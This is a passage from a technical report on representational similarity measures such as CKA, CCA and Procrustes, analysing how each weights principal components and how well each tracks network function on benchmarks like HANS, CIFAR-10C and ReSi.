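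The same trick can make unrelated layers look alike. Two unrelated layers of this size have a CKA of about 0.01, but moving the same tenth of the inputs by 30 units in both raises it to about 0.96, because the split between moved and unmoved inputs now dominates both tables. Neither layer has become more useful for any task except telling the two groups apart.

Procrustes has the same weakness in a milder form (see the table), because normalisation shrinks all the other inputs when one moves far away. CCA is barely affected. The moved input affects only one of the 100 directions, and the mean CCA score counts each direction equally, so the distance cannot exceed 0.01. For this kind of harmless change, the measures rank in the reverse of their order for a change of seed on BERT, where CKA was the most specific and CCA-based measures were the least.

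These manipulations are deliberate, and the calculation does not show how often ordinary training produces anything similar, but it is a reason to check the data behind a surprising CKA score. If removing a few inputs with unusually large activations changes the score greatly, the score reflects those inputs more than the layer.

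## Why CKA and CCA fail in opposite directions

CKA responds too weakly to deleted components, and CCA-based measures respond too strongly to a change of seed. Both faults come from how each measure weights principal components of different variance. The weights are easiest to see when two representations have the same singular vectors and differ only in their singular values, a case Ding and colleagues use to compare the measures.

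### Two layers with the same singular vectors

Let $X=U\,\mathrm{diag}(a_1,\dots,a_p)\,V^\top$ and $Y=U\,\mathrm{diag}(b_1,\dots,b_p)\,V^\top$. Both layers spread the inputs along the same directions but stretch those directions by different amounts. Then $X^\top Y=V\,\mathrm{diag}(a_ib_i)\,V^\top$, whose singular values are the products $a_ib_i$. Putting these into the general formulas gives

$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}=\sum_i a_i^2+\sum_i b_i^2-2\sum_i a_ib_i=\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2$$

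$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i a_i^2b_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^4}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^4}}$$

Procrustes adds up the squared differences between singular values. CKA depends on products of their squares, so large singular values affect it far more than small ones. CCA does not depend on the singular values as long as they are not zero. Each column of *U* is a weighted sum of the neurons in *X* and also of those in *Y*, so every canonical correlation equals 1 and the CCA distance is zero.

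### Two worked examples

Take a layer with singular values 10, 3 and 1. Its components have variances in the ratio 100 : 9 : 1. First we delete the two smaller components. CKA becomes

$$\frac{10^2\cdot 10^2}{\sqrt{10^4+3^4+1^4}\cdot 10^2}=\frac{100}{\sqrt{10{,}082}}\approx 0.996$$

We scale both layers to norm 1 before computing the Procrustes distance, which is then $2-2\cdot 10/\sqrt{110}\approx 0.093$. CCA finds one perfect correlation, and we count the two missing correlations as zero.

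In the second example, we keep all three singular values but replace the smallest component with an unrelated direction, as changing the random seed might. CKA is then $(10^4+3^4)/10{,}082$, the Procrustes distance is $2-2\cdot 109/110$, and CCA gives two correlations of 1 and one of 0. The table adds a third change, deleting the largest component.

| Change to the layer | CKA distance | Procrustes distance | Mean CCA distance |
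|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the two smaller components | 0.004 | 0.093 | 0.667 |
| Replace the smallest by an unrelated direction | 0.0001 | 0.018 | 0.333 |
| Delete the largest component | 0.910 | 1.397 | 0.333 |

The first row tests sensitivity if the deleted components mattered to a probe. A good measure should then give a large distance, and only CCA clearly does. The second row tests specificity if the smallest component held only noise. A good measure should then give almost no distance, and CKA does best.

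The third row shows how strongly CKA responds when the largest component is deleted first. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports the same behaviour on synthetic representations, and a similar response from Procrustes. Mean CCA gives the same distance whether we delete the largest component or replace the smallest.

A weighting that counted the middle component heavily and ignored the smallest would handle both of the first two examples, but no weighting works when the same component can be either signal or noise. Suppose two layers have identical activations, but the smallest component separates two classes in one layer and is pure seed noise in the other. Replacing that component produces the same pair of matrices in both cases. The answer should be "different" in the first case and "same" in the second, but any measure computed from the two matrices alone must give the same answer for both,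 because the cases differ only in the labels or the later layers.

### Perturbing one component at a time

The second example is a small instance of an experiment by Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They took five sets of electrode recordings from monkeys, replaced one principal component of each with random noise of the same variance, and compared the result with the original. If $\lambda_i=a_i^2$ is the variance along component *i* (up to a constant), perturbing component *k* gives approximately

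$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad 1-\mathrm{NBS}\approx\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

The normalised Bures similarity (NBS) equals $\|X^\top Y\|_*$ for representations of norm 1, so the normalised Procrustes distance is $2(1 - \mathrm{NBS})$. The approximation assumes the noise is nearly uncorrelated with the other components, which holds when there are many inputs. The measured scores followed both formulas closely.

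When a component is perturbed, CKA similarity falls in proportion to the square of that component's variance, while Procrustes similarity falls in proportion to the variance itself. If one component has a tenth of another's variance, perturbing it lowers Procrustes similarity a tenth as much and CKA similarity a hundredth as much.

Mean CCA weights every component equally. PWCCA weights components roughly in proportion to their singular values if each component is spread evenly over the neurons and the CCA directions coincide with the principal components. For the layer with singular values 10, 3 and 1, the weights are as follows.

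| Measure | Weight proportional to | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| PWCCA (roughly) | $a_i$ | 71% | 21% | 7% |
| Procrustes | $a_i^2$ | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| CKA | $a_i^4$ | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.01% |

On BERT, PWCCA was the first of the measures to detect component deletion, and CKA was the last. Their order was reversed in the simple seed test.

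Cloos and colleagues worked mainly with angular Procrustes, the arccosine of NBS. The arccosine is steep near 1, so it magnifies small departures from perfect similarity. Replacing the smallest component in our example gives an angular Procrustes distance of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than 800 times the CKA distance. Most of that gap comes from the arccosine. If we apply it to CKA too, the CKA distance rises to 0.009 and the ratio falls to about ten. The arccosine preserves the order of the scores, so it cannot change a rank correlation.

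In another experiment, Cloos and colleagues started from random data and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to a recording. The adjusted data captured the recording's smaller components at moderate scores under angular Procrustes, but only at much higher scores under CKA. For one recording, even with CKA close to its maximum, a classifier identified the animal's current task less accurately from the adjusted data than from the recording itself.

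Trained language models can have far more lopsided spectra than 10, 3, 1. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in layer 4 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the first component held 93.28 percent of the variance and the second held 0.74 percent. By the formula above, replacing every component except the first with noise would produce a CKA distance below 0.001. The Procrustes distance would be about 0.13. After the model's final normalisation step, the first component's share was only 5.97 percent, so CKA's insensitivity to smaller components depends heavily on where in the model we record activations.

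CKA shows the same concentration in comparisons of neighbouring layers. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in chat versions of LLaMA 2, CKA closely followed the agreement between the top three components. The match disappeared when the comparison included the top ten components.

### From one layer to the seed tests

Real layers do not share their singular vectors. Kornblith and colleagues give the general formulas. If $u_i$ and $u'_j$ are the left singular vectors of *X* and *Y*, and $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda'_j$ their squared singular values, then

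$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,u'_j\rangle^2,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda'_j\langle u_i,u'_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}}$$

The two scores add up the same overlaps between directions, but CKA weights each overlap by the variances of both directions.

Networks trained from different seeds share mainly their largest components. In the last layer before the classifier, which had 64 units, Kornblith and colleagues found that the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. If ten directions matched perfectly and the other 54 were unrelated, the mean CCA distance between the two layers would be about 0.8, even though they matched in every direction needed to separate the classes.

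Ding and colleagues suggest that small components are more easily preserved from layer to layer within a network than shared between networks trained from different seeds. An invented example shows how this could produce the BERT results. Suppose changing the seed leaves correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 between corresponding components of our three-component layer. Changing the depth keeps the directions but alters the singular values from 10, 3, 1 to 6, 6, 2.

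| Change | CKA distance | Procrustes distance | Mean CCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.195 | 0.282 | 0.533 |
| Depth | 0.234 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Deletion of the two smaller components | 0.004 | 0.093 | 0.667 |

CKA ranks the change of depth above the change of seed, as the specificity test requires. CCA misses the change of depth entirely, and Procrustes gives the two changes nearly equal distances. With the seed distance as the threshold, CCA detects the deletion, while the deletion distance is only a third of the threshold for Procrustes and 2 percent for CKA. Procrustes could pass or fail with different numbers, but over a wide range of them CKA would still miss the deletion and CCA would still miss the change of depth.

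### Does variance indicate importance?

Whether either behaviour is a failure depends on how much small components matter to function, and we can't determine this from the algebra that gives the weights. If a component's variance indicates how much it matters, CKA is right to neglect the small components and CCA is wrong to count them. If small components matter as much as large ones, the reverse is true.

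A low-variance direction can carry all the information about a class. In the earlier example of a four-component layer, the only component that separated positive from negative film reviews accounted for 3 percent of the variance. Deleting that component reduces a sentiment probe's accuracy to chance but produces a CKA distance of only 0.0008.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found a similar effect in trained networks. They trained a small network with 32 binary inputs on two tasks at once. The easy task was reporting one input, and the hard task was reporting whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the first two principal components of its last hidden layer split the inputs into two clusters by the easy task alone. The hard task appeared only in later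 components. Pushing the activations along the hard task's direction flipped the network's answers to that task without changing its easy-task answers, so the direction affected the output despite its low variance.

How much variance a feature takes up also depends on the architecture. When Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape, colour took up most variance in plain convolutional networks and shape did in ResNets, even though both kinds learned colour fastest. A comparison weighted by variance could therefore rate two such networks as dissimilar even though they perform the same three tasks.

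The language model GPT-2 is an extreme case. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two of the 768 directions in its final layer held 90 percent of the variance. Removing the variation along those two directions barely worsened next-word prediction. Keeping only the top 32 components, which held about 99 percent of the variance, raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 29.3 to 269. Small changes along the eight directions of highest variance affected the model's output less than changes of the same size in random directions.

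CKA would get both of these changes wrong, barely registering the second and greatly overstating the first, which is nearly harmless. The spectrum that Quemy reports implies a CKA of at most about 0.12 between the intact layer and the layer without its top two directions. Mean CCA would give a distance of 2/768, or 0.003, for the same change, so on this layer CCA is specific and CKA is not. Noise can also make CKA overstate a difference. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) proves that adding enough irrelevant high-variance noise pushes CKA towards zero between otherwise identical representations.

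GPT-2 isn't typical in this respect. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, variance was spread over many more directions, and keeping the high-variance ones worked about as well as keeping those that most affect the output. But all six models needed 70 to 90 percent of their width to stay within 5 percent of their original perplexity, which is a good reason to distrust any measure that uses only a handful of components, for any model.

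*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. I find this definition sensible, but the paper also reports that sensitivity is about the same in every direction. Importance would then be as concentrated as variance, which doesn't fit the paper's finding that keeping only the high-variance directions of GPT-2 ruins its predictions. Quemy's result that the output responds very unequally to different directions fits that finding better. Either way, sensitivity depends on the later layers, which CKA, CCA and Procrustes don't use.

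The same problem occurs in raw images. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) split photographs into the directions that explain the most pixel variance and those that explain the least. Classifiers trained on the low-variance part were more accurate, except on datasets without backgrounds.

### What the algebra leaves unexplained

Ding and colleagues found that Procrustes was close to the best measure on most of their BERT benchmarks, and its intermediate weighting is a plausible reason. On the 100 fine-tuned BERT models, for instance, Spearman's rho with accuracy on the difficult sentence pairs was 0.568 for PWCCA, 0.551 for Procrustes and 0.462 for CKA. We would expect this order if part of the functional difference lay in smaller components. But an intermediate weighting is good only if the function is distributed across components in a way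 that matches it, and the formulas give no reason to expect this in BERT.

The weights also don't predict some of the results. Mean CCA gives small components more weight than PWCCA does, yet it scored higher on the BERT depth benchmark. On the SVHN vision transformers, Procrustes scored below both CKA and PWCCA in Balogh and Jelasity's specificity test, although its weights lie between theirs. The preprocessing differences described earlier may be responsible.

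Procrustes also performs unevenly in other tests, though not always on the same architectures. *ReSi* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reports an ImageNet-100 test in which the angular form of Procrustes scored 0.74 on the vision transformer ViT-B/32 and CKA scored only 0.37 (1 is perfect). On ResNet-18, Procrustes scored 0.71 and CKA 0.90. Each measure uses the same formula on every network, so the reversal must come from the spectra of the layers, from where in those spectra the relevant information lies, or from how the researchers built the matrices. To separate these causes, researchers would need to publish the spectra and the probe accuracy of each group of components alongside the scores.

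## Separating networks that behave differently

Two networks trained from different random seeds can share an architecture, training set and test accuracy, yet behave differently on data unlike their training data. A good measure should give such a pair a large distance, because the change of seed has altered the networks' function. These pairs are hard to separate because the networks' design doesn't show which pairs differ. Networks from different architecture families are easier to separate, but it is less clear that a measure should separate them.

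### Equal on ordinary data, different on shifted data

Ding and colleagues studied the hard case with three collections of 100 networks. They computed distances on ordinary inputs and compared them with accuracy on shifted data, which differs systematically from the training set. Because this accuracy describes the whole network, they scored each layer separately, using the most accurate network as the reference, and averaged the scores over layers.

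The first collection contains the fine-tuned BERT models described earlier, which predict whether one sentence implies another. The shifted test came from HANS, a dataset of misleading sentence pairs. For example, "the lawyer thanked the senator" does not imply "the senator thanked the lawyer", although the words are the same. A model that predicts implication whenever the words match gets every such pair wrong.

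The second collection contains smaller BERT models, one for every combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. Ding and colleagues tested these on antonyms and numerical reasoning. The third contains ResNet-14 image networks, whose accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 90.2 percent with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. The shifted test was CIFAR-10C, the corrupted photographs mentioned earlier. The table gives Spearman's rho.

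| Networks | Shifted test | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, one pretrained network, 100 fine-tuning seeds | HANS | 0.462 | 0.568 | 0.551 |
| BERT medium, 10 pretraining and 10 fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.227 | 0.204 | 0.243 |
| BERT medium, the same networks | Numbers | 0.122 | 0.031 | 0.071 |
| ResNet-14, 100 training seeds | CIFAR-10C | 0.057 | not computed | 0.060 |

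The last row uses the figures from the paper's appendix because the main results table mistakenly gives CKA's rho as 0.041, which is Procrustes' Kendall's tau. The error makes Procrustes look clearly better than CKA, though the two score about the same.

Kendall's tau can be used to calculate how often a measure correctly ranks two randomly chosen networks by their accuracy gap from the reference. If there are no ties, this fraction is (1 + tau)/2. On HANS, it is 71 percent for PWCCA, 70 percent for Procrustes and 66 percent for CKA. On CIFAR-10C, it is 52 percent for both measures, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

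The averages for CIFAR-10C also hide some correlations in the wrong direction. For photographs with altered contrast, rho was −0.225 for Procrustes and −0.145 for CKA, so networks further from the reference tended to have accuracies closer to the reference's. The highest rho for either measure was only 0.171, on one type of noise.

### Which layers carry the difference

On HANS, the ranking of the measures depended on the layer. In layers 6 and 7 of BERT, CKA had the highest rho of the three measures (0.641 and 0.658). In layer 12, its rho was 0.192, compared with 0.574 for PWCCA and 0.465 for Procrustes. When Ding and colleagues resampled the models, PWCCA's lead over Procrustes and Procrustes' lead over CKA were statistically significant in layers 8 to 12, but only sometimes in earlier layers.

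CKA's weakness in the last layer fits its emphasis on large components. Fine-tuning probably makes the largest components of that layer reflect the answers to ordinary sentence pairs, on which the 100 models largely agree. The features that distinguish a model relying on shared words would then lie in smaller components, which have little effect on CKA. Mean CCA correlation, which weights all components equally, supports this explanation. Its rho was 0.609 in layer 12 and averaged 0.58 over all twelve layers, slightly above PWCCA's average.

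### Why the other collections are harder

Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results outside HANS. The networks' accuracies on the other shifted tests varied less, so there was less to predict. It may also be harder to track function when the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds both vary.

All the HANS models started from the same pretrained network, so they share most of their directions, and the distance between two of them mainly reflects what fine-tuning changed. In the BERT medium collection, only nine of the other 99 models share the reference's pretraining seed. The reference's distances to the remaining 90 also reflect everything that differs between two pretraining runs, most of which may have nothing to do with antonyms or numbers. The image networks have no common starting point.

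We cannot tell from these results which reason matters more, because the collection with the widest range of accuracies is also the one with a shared starting point. An easy check would be to select HANS models whose accuracies fall within a narrow band and recompute the correlations. If the correlations dropped to around 0.1, the range of accuracies would be enough to explain the poor results elsewhere.

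### When a seed difference should count

The HANS result led Ding and colleagues to qualify their rule that a change of seed is harmless. Suppose two models both get 84 percent of ordinary sentence pairs right, but one scores 5 percent on HANS and the other 55 percent. The distance between them should be near zero if the standard is ordinary accuracy, but large if it is HANS accuracy.

The second demand is better justified, because one functional difference is enough to warrant a large distance. Errors of specificity are therefore harder to prove than errors of sensitivity. If a measure puts two networks far apart and they have behaved the same on every test so far, the next test may still reveal a difference.

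The same problem affects the component-deletion test. If some of the networks used to set its seed threshold differ in function, a measure that detects those differences must exceed a higher threshold than one that misses them.

The HANS result is weak support for PWCCA's strong response to the seed, because PWCCA's advantage over Procrustes was only 0.017 and only the fine-tuning seed varied. When the pretraining seed varied as well, PWCCA had the lowest correlation of the three measures on both tests. As far as these two tests show, most of its response to a pretraining seed does not correspond to differences in how the networks behave.

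Some researchers avoid the problem by defining the distance between two representations as the difference in their accuracy on a few probes. Ding and colleagues object that a few probes can miss differences, whereas a distance computed from the representations may point to behaviour that nobody had thought to test. Differences between the HANS models, for example, could be missed because the models' ordinary accuracy did not show how widely their accuracy on HANS varied.

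### Measuring how well families separate

Separation tests use family labels, such as "convolutional network" or "transformer", in place of accuracy gaps. The usual score is d-prime, a quantity from signal detection theory, which compares pairs of networks within a family with pairs from two families:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}$$

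$\mu$ is the mean similarity of each kind of pair and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. If similarity averages 0.80 within families and 0.60 between them, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both cases, d-prime is 0.20/0.10, or 2. If the scores are also normally distributed, a within-family pair would be more similar than a between-family pair about 92 percent of the time.

Means of 0.98 and 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.01 also give a d-prime of 2, so the score does not depend on the measure's scale. But squaring all the similarities changes d-prime, even though it preserves their order. Two other common scores are the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and the silhouette score. AUC is the proportion of comparisons in which a within-family pair is more similar than a between-family pair, so it depends only on order. The silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where *a* is a network's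 average distance to its own family and *b* is its average distance to another family. With distances of 0.20 and 0.40, as in the first example, it is 0.5.

*Measuring the Measures* applied all three scores to 35 vision models trained on ImageNet. The models form six families: supervised convolutional networks, supervised transformers, self-supervised versions of both (trained without labels), and two hybrid designs, ConvNeXt and Swin. The inputs were 50 images from each of the thousand classes, and the representations came from the last layer before the classifier.

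Three of the study's four measures have not appeared earlier in this report. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes a table for each network of the dissimilarities between its representations of different inputs, then correlates the two tables. Soft matching pairs individual neurons across the networks, allowing one neuron to be shared among several partners. Linear predictivity fits a regression from one representation to the other and scores the predictions.

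| Measure | Permitted fit between the networks | d-prime | Silhouette | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | none | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.926 |
| Soft matching | pairing of neurons | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.899 |
| Procrustes | rotation or reflection | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.898 |
| Linear predictivity | any linear map | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.814 |

Among the three measures that fit one network to another, those with more flexible fits separate the families less well. A flexible fit can remove the differences that distinguish two families.

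The measures appear closer together in AUC than in d-prime, and soft matching and Procrustes have almost the same AUC. If the scores were normally distributed, a d-prime of 3.95 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.997, well above RSA's 0.926. The d-primes are averages over pairs of families, so a few very distinct pairs can raise them, while the AUC pools all the comparisons. Pooling introduces its own bias, because supervised convolutional networks make up 14 of the 35 models and supply 91 of the 125 within-family pairs.

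*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* extended the comparison to CKA and the CCA-based measures, using the same 35 models. Linear CKA had a d-prime of 3.91, close to RSA's score. The two measures are equivalent when both are suitably centred. PWCCA reached 1.55 and SVCCA 1.02, below the 2.09 for linear predictivity. The low CCA scores can't be due to too few inputs, because the comparison used 50,000 images and each layer had at most a few thousand neurons.

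The paper also combined the measures using similarity network fusion, a method from genetics. It builds a graph of nearest neighbours for each measure, then repeatedly updates each graph using the others. This strengthens links shared by several measures. The fused similarity had a d-prime of 12.42, about three times that of the best single measure. Simple averaging did not produce a comparable gain. Part of the increase may come from the method itself, since strengthening links among near neighbours tightens existing clusters and so reduces the spread in the denominator of d-prime.

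### Evidence against a simple ranking

Geometry-preserving measures such as CKA and RSA may not be generally better at identifying what kind of network produced a representation. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) describes an earlier study in which Han and colleagues used each measure to find the best match for a target network among several candidates. When the candidates included the target's own architecture, CKA ranked it first. When that architecture was absent, CKA did not distinguish well between convolutional networks and transformers, and linear regression, scored on held-out data, was somewhat less likely than CKA to select the wrong family.

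A high d-prime means that families differ on average, while Han and colleagues' test depends on the single best match. One transformer that happens to resemble a convolutional network can be that match without changing the averages much.

Avitan and Golan provide better evidence against flexible fits. They used 20 vision models to predict people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures, fitting a linear map to each model's representation. They then simulated choices from one fitted model at a time, refitted all 20 models to the simulated data, and checked whether the model that had generated the data predicted it best. With an unrestricted linear map, it did so in fewer than 80 percent of the simulations, even with millions of simulated choices. Chance was 5 percent, so the fits still carried a lot of information about which model had generated the data. Avitan and Golan attribute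 the errors mainly to the way fitting changes a representation's geometry.

### Is a family label a functional difference?

Architecture and training method describe how a network was built, but not necessarily what it does. *Measuring the Measures* acknowledges that its standard rests on human intuition about which models belong together.

The fused similarities give a reason to doubt that intuition. When *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* grouped the models without using their labels, self-supervised convolutional networks clustered with self-supervised transformers on ImageNet, further from supervised networks of their own architecture. ConvNeXt and Swin clustered with transformers trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. If these groups reflect real similarities, the separation test lowers a measure's score for correctly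 detecting them. The self-supervised clusters changed with CIFAR images, so the groups depend partly on the inputs.

A measure can also get credit for detecting differences that do not affect function. For example, CKA would tend to separate Lampinen and colleagues' plain convolutional networks from their ResNets, which performed the same tasks but distributed their variance differently.

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, directly tested family labels against behaviour. They compared 19 vision models on 20 image datasets. Seventeen datasets kept ImageNet categories with altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes or rotated photographs, and the other three required new tasks with textures, flowers and faces. For each dataset they trained a linear classifier on every model's representation and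 compared the classifiers' answers on held-out images. Their nine behavioural measures included the correlation of class scores, the similarity of confusion tables, and agreement on which images a model got right.

Behavioural measures easily separated trained networks from untrained ones, and even the weakest had a d-prime of 1.68. For convolutional networks against transformers, the best behavioural measure reached only 0.61, while soft matching, applied to the representations, reached 1.61. Soft matching therefore detected a difference between the architectures that hardly appeared in their patterns of errors.

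Bo and colleagues report that transformers were consistently more accurate than convolutional networks, and most of the tests described so far use accuracy as their standard of function. They set accuracy aside because they wanted to know whether models make similar mistakes. The two families therefore differ in function when judged by accuracy but barely differ when judged by their mistakes. A separation test is evidence about function only when somebody has measured how the families' behaviour differs.

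### Agreement with behaviour

Bo and colleagues then did an analysis without the labels. For each representational measure, they correlated the similarities of all pairs of models with the similarities in behaviour, averaged over the nine behavioural measures.

| Measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
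| CCA | 0.22 |

Procrustes agrees best with behaviour, although it separated architecture families less well than RSA and soft matching did in the larger study. Choosing the measure with the highest d-prime for architecture may therefore mean accepting less agreement with behaviour. The behavioural measures also agreed more with one another (mean correlation 0.85) than the representational measures did (0.58). This makes behaviour a more consistent standard, though it may not be a complete one.

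It is unclear how well these correlations hold among trained networks. The 19 models include untrained versions of four architectures, so at least 60 of the 171 pairs join a trained network to an untrained one. Those pairs differ greatly in behaviour, and any measure that detects training will correctly score them as dissimilar. Procrustes separated trained from untrained networks with a d-prime of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity, so its correlation with behaviour may come largely from this distinction. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they examined coarse differences and did not test variation in initialisation. Recomputing the correlations for trained networks alone would show how strong they remain.

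CCA may also have scored low because it had too few images. Ten of the 13 kinds of layer in the study have at least 2,048 neurons, while the datasets mostly hold between 160 and 1,500 images. If Bo and colleagues applied CCA to the full layers, most of its correlations would have equalled 1 whatever the networks had learned, for the reason given by Kornblith and colleagues' theorem. The low score would then be little evidence of how well CCA follows behaviour when it has enough images.

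### The six tests of ReSi

Most of these studies use one standard and a few measures. *ReSi*, a benchmark presented at ICLR in 2025, applies six tests to 24 measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two tests use the behaviour of networks that differ only in their random seed. Three use groups of five networks, with each group deliberately trained differently. The sixth compares layers within a single network, on the assumption that layers further apart are less similar.

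The table describes the tests and gives results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. The last column gives Jaccard similarity, which for each input is the number of nearest neighbours shared by both representations divided by the total number of distinct neighbours across the two.

| Test | What the measure should reflect | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
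| Accuracy difference | Gaps in accuracy between seeds | 0.36 | −0.02 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Output difference | Gaps in predicted class probabilities between seeds | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Label randomisation | Whether the training labels were true, or partly or wholly random | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | How reliably an added feature gave away the label in training | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
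| Augmentation | How heavily the training images were altered | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Layer order | The distance between layers in one network | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The others are areas under a precision-recall curve, which equal 1 if every pair from the same group scores above every pair from different groups. Random scores would give an area roughly equal to the proportion of pairs that come from the same group. With five groups of five networks, that is 50 pairs out of 300, or 0.17.

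Scores differ more between tests than between measures. On shortcuts, 17 of the 24 measures score at least 0.97, but none exceeds 0.36 on accuracy differences. Common measures evidently distinguish networks that learned from different signals, but are poor at ordering networks that learned the same task from different seeds. The CIFAR-10C results showed the same weakness in a much larger collection.

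The groups in *ReSi* are also better evidence of functional differences than architecture families are. A network that learned to follow a shortcut should give wrong answers when the shortcut points to the wrong class, and the researchers checked the models' validation performance to confirm that training had the intended effect. They acknowledge that two networks with identical behaviour could work differently inside, so the correct distance between some networks in the same group may be larger than the test allows.

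### Does any measure win throughout?

In the table, CKA ranks first or ties for first among CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes on every test, but other vision settings gave different results. Across all image tests, datasets and architectures, CKA ranked eighth of the 24 measures. Jaccard similarity ranked first, despite its negative correlation with accuracy differences in the table's setting. CKA ranked first for language and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes ranked in the upper half in all three domains, which partly supports Ding and colleagues' view of it as a consistent baseline, but it did not rank first in any of them.

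The ranking of two measures on the same test can reverse when the architecture changes. On the augmentation test, for instance, CKA did better than Procrustes with ResNet-18 but worse with a vision transformer. A measure's high average rank is therefore little help to someone who wants to compare two particular networks.

For BERT models trained to classify film reviews, PWCCA's correlation with accuracy differences was −0.33 in *ReSi*, although its correlation with HANS accuracy had been 0.57 in the earlier study. Unlike that study, *ReSi* used ten models per test, drew them from BERT networks with different pretraining seeds, and measured accuracy on ordinary sentences, where the models' scores probably differ little. Any of these differences could explain the change, but the pretraining seeds are a plausible cause, given PWCCA's low scores on the BERT medium collection.

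Preprocessing also affects the results. The benchmark includes two forms of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale each representation to norm 1. On the label randomisation test with BERT, the scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled one 0.86. Scaling removes the overall size of the activations, which apparently helped to distinguish networks that had memorised random labels. On the augmentation test with ResNet-18, the scaled version did better, scoring 0.71 against 0.58.

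The researchers recommend Jaccard similarity for images, CKA or distance correlation (a relative of CKA that uses distances between inputs) for text, and neighbour-based measures for graphs. They advise readers interested in a particular kind of difference to look at the test closest to it. This is sensible, but all the tests except layer order use only the last hidden layer, so the advice may not hold for earlier layers.

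### Measures from diffusion geometry

In 2026, *From Layers to Networks* introduced new versions of CKA and distance correlation and tested them on ReSi and on Ding and colleagues' benchmark for shifted data. These versions use a random walk over the inputs, in which a step between two inputs is more likely if a layer represents them as similar.

To construct the walk, we start from the centred table of dot products, $K=XX^\top$, multiply it by a small positive number $\alpha$, and add $1/n$ to every entry. Each row of *K* sums to zero, so each row of the result sums to 1. We choose $\alpha$ as large as possible without making any entry negative. The entries of the resulting matrix *P* can then serve as probabilities of moving from one input to another:

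$$P=\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\alpha K$$

Centring *P* removes the added constant, and CKA ignores the factor $\alpha$, so CKA computed from *P* is the same as before. The reformulation is useful when we change *P*. The multi-scale version raises *P* to a power *t*, which gives the probabilities of moving between inputs in *t* steps. The alternating version multiplies the matrices of several layers together, so two inputs are strongly connected if a path links them through similar inputs in successive layers. The alternating version compares whole networks rather than individual layers, as ordinary CKA does.

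*From Layers to Networks* reports state-of-the-art results for these measures on accuracy and output differences in both language and vision, and on the benchmark for shifted data. Earlier measures did worst on these tests, so the improvement would be valuable if other researchers can reproduce it.

It is not obvious why the multi-scale version should help. Because *K* times a constant vector is zero, the mixed terms vanish when we multiply *P* by itself:

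$$P^t=\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\alpha^tK^t$$

Multi-scale linear CKA is therefore ordinary CKA with each component's variance raised to the power *t*, which makes the largest components even more dominant. In the earlier example of a layer with singular values 10, 3 and 1, deleting the two smaller components gives a CKA distance of 0.004. With *t* = 2, the distance is 0.00003. Ding and colleagues suggested that CKA may track accuracy on shifted data poorly because it neglects smaller components. If CKA with *t* = 2 tracks that accuracy better, even though it neglects those components more, their explanation needs revising, at least for the networks in question.

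The alternating version has a more straightforward advantage, which is that it draws on several layers and so is less affected by a bad choice of layer. On HANS, CKA's correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.192 to 0.658 depending on the layer. The alternating version also receives more information than single-layer measures. A fair comparison would give those measures the same layers, for example by averaging their scores over them, and would choose the power *t* and the set of layers using networks outside the benchmark.

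## Whether accuracy and stitching are fair standards of function

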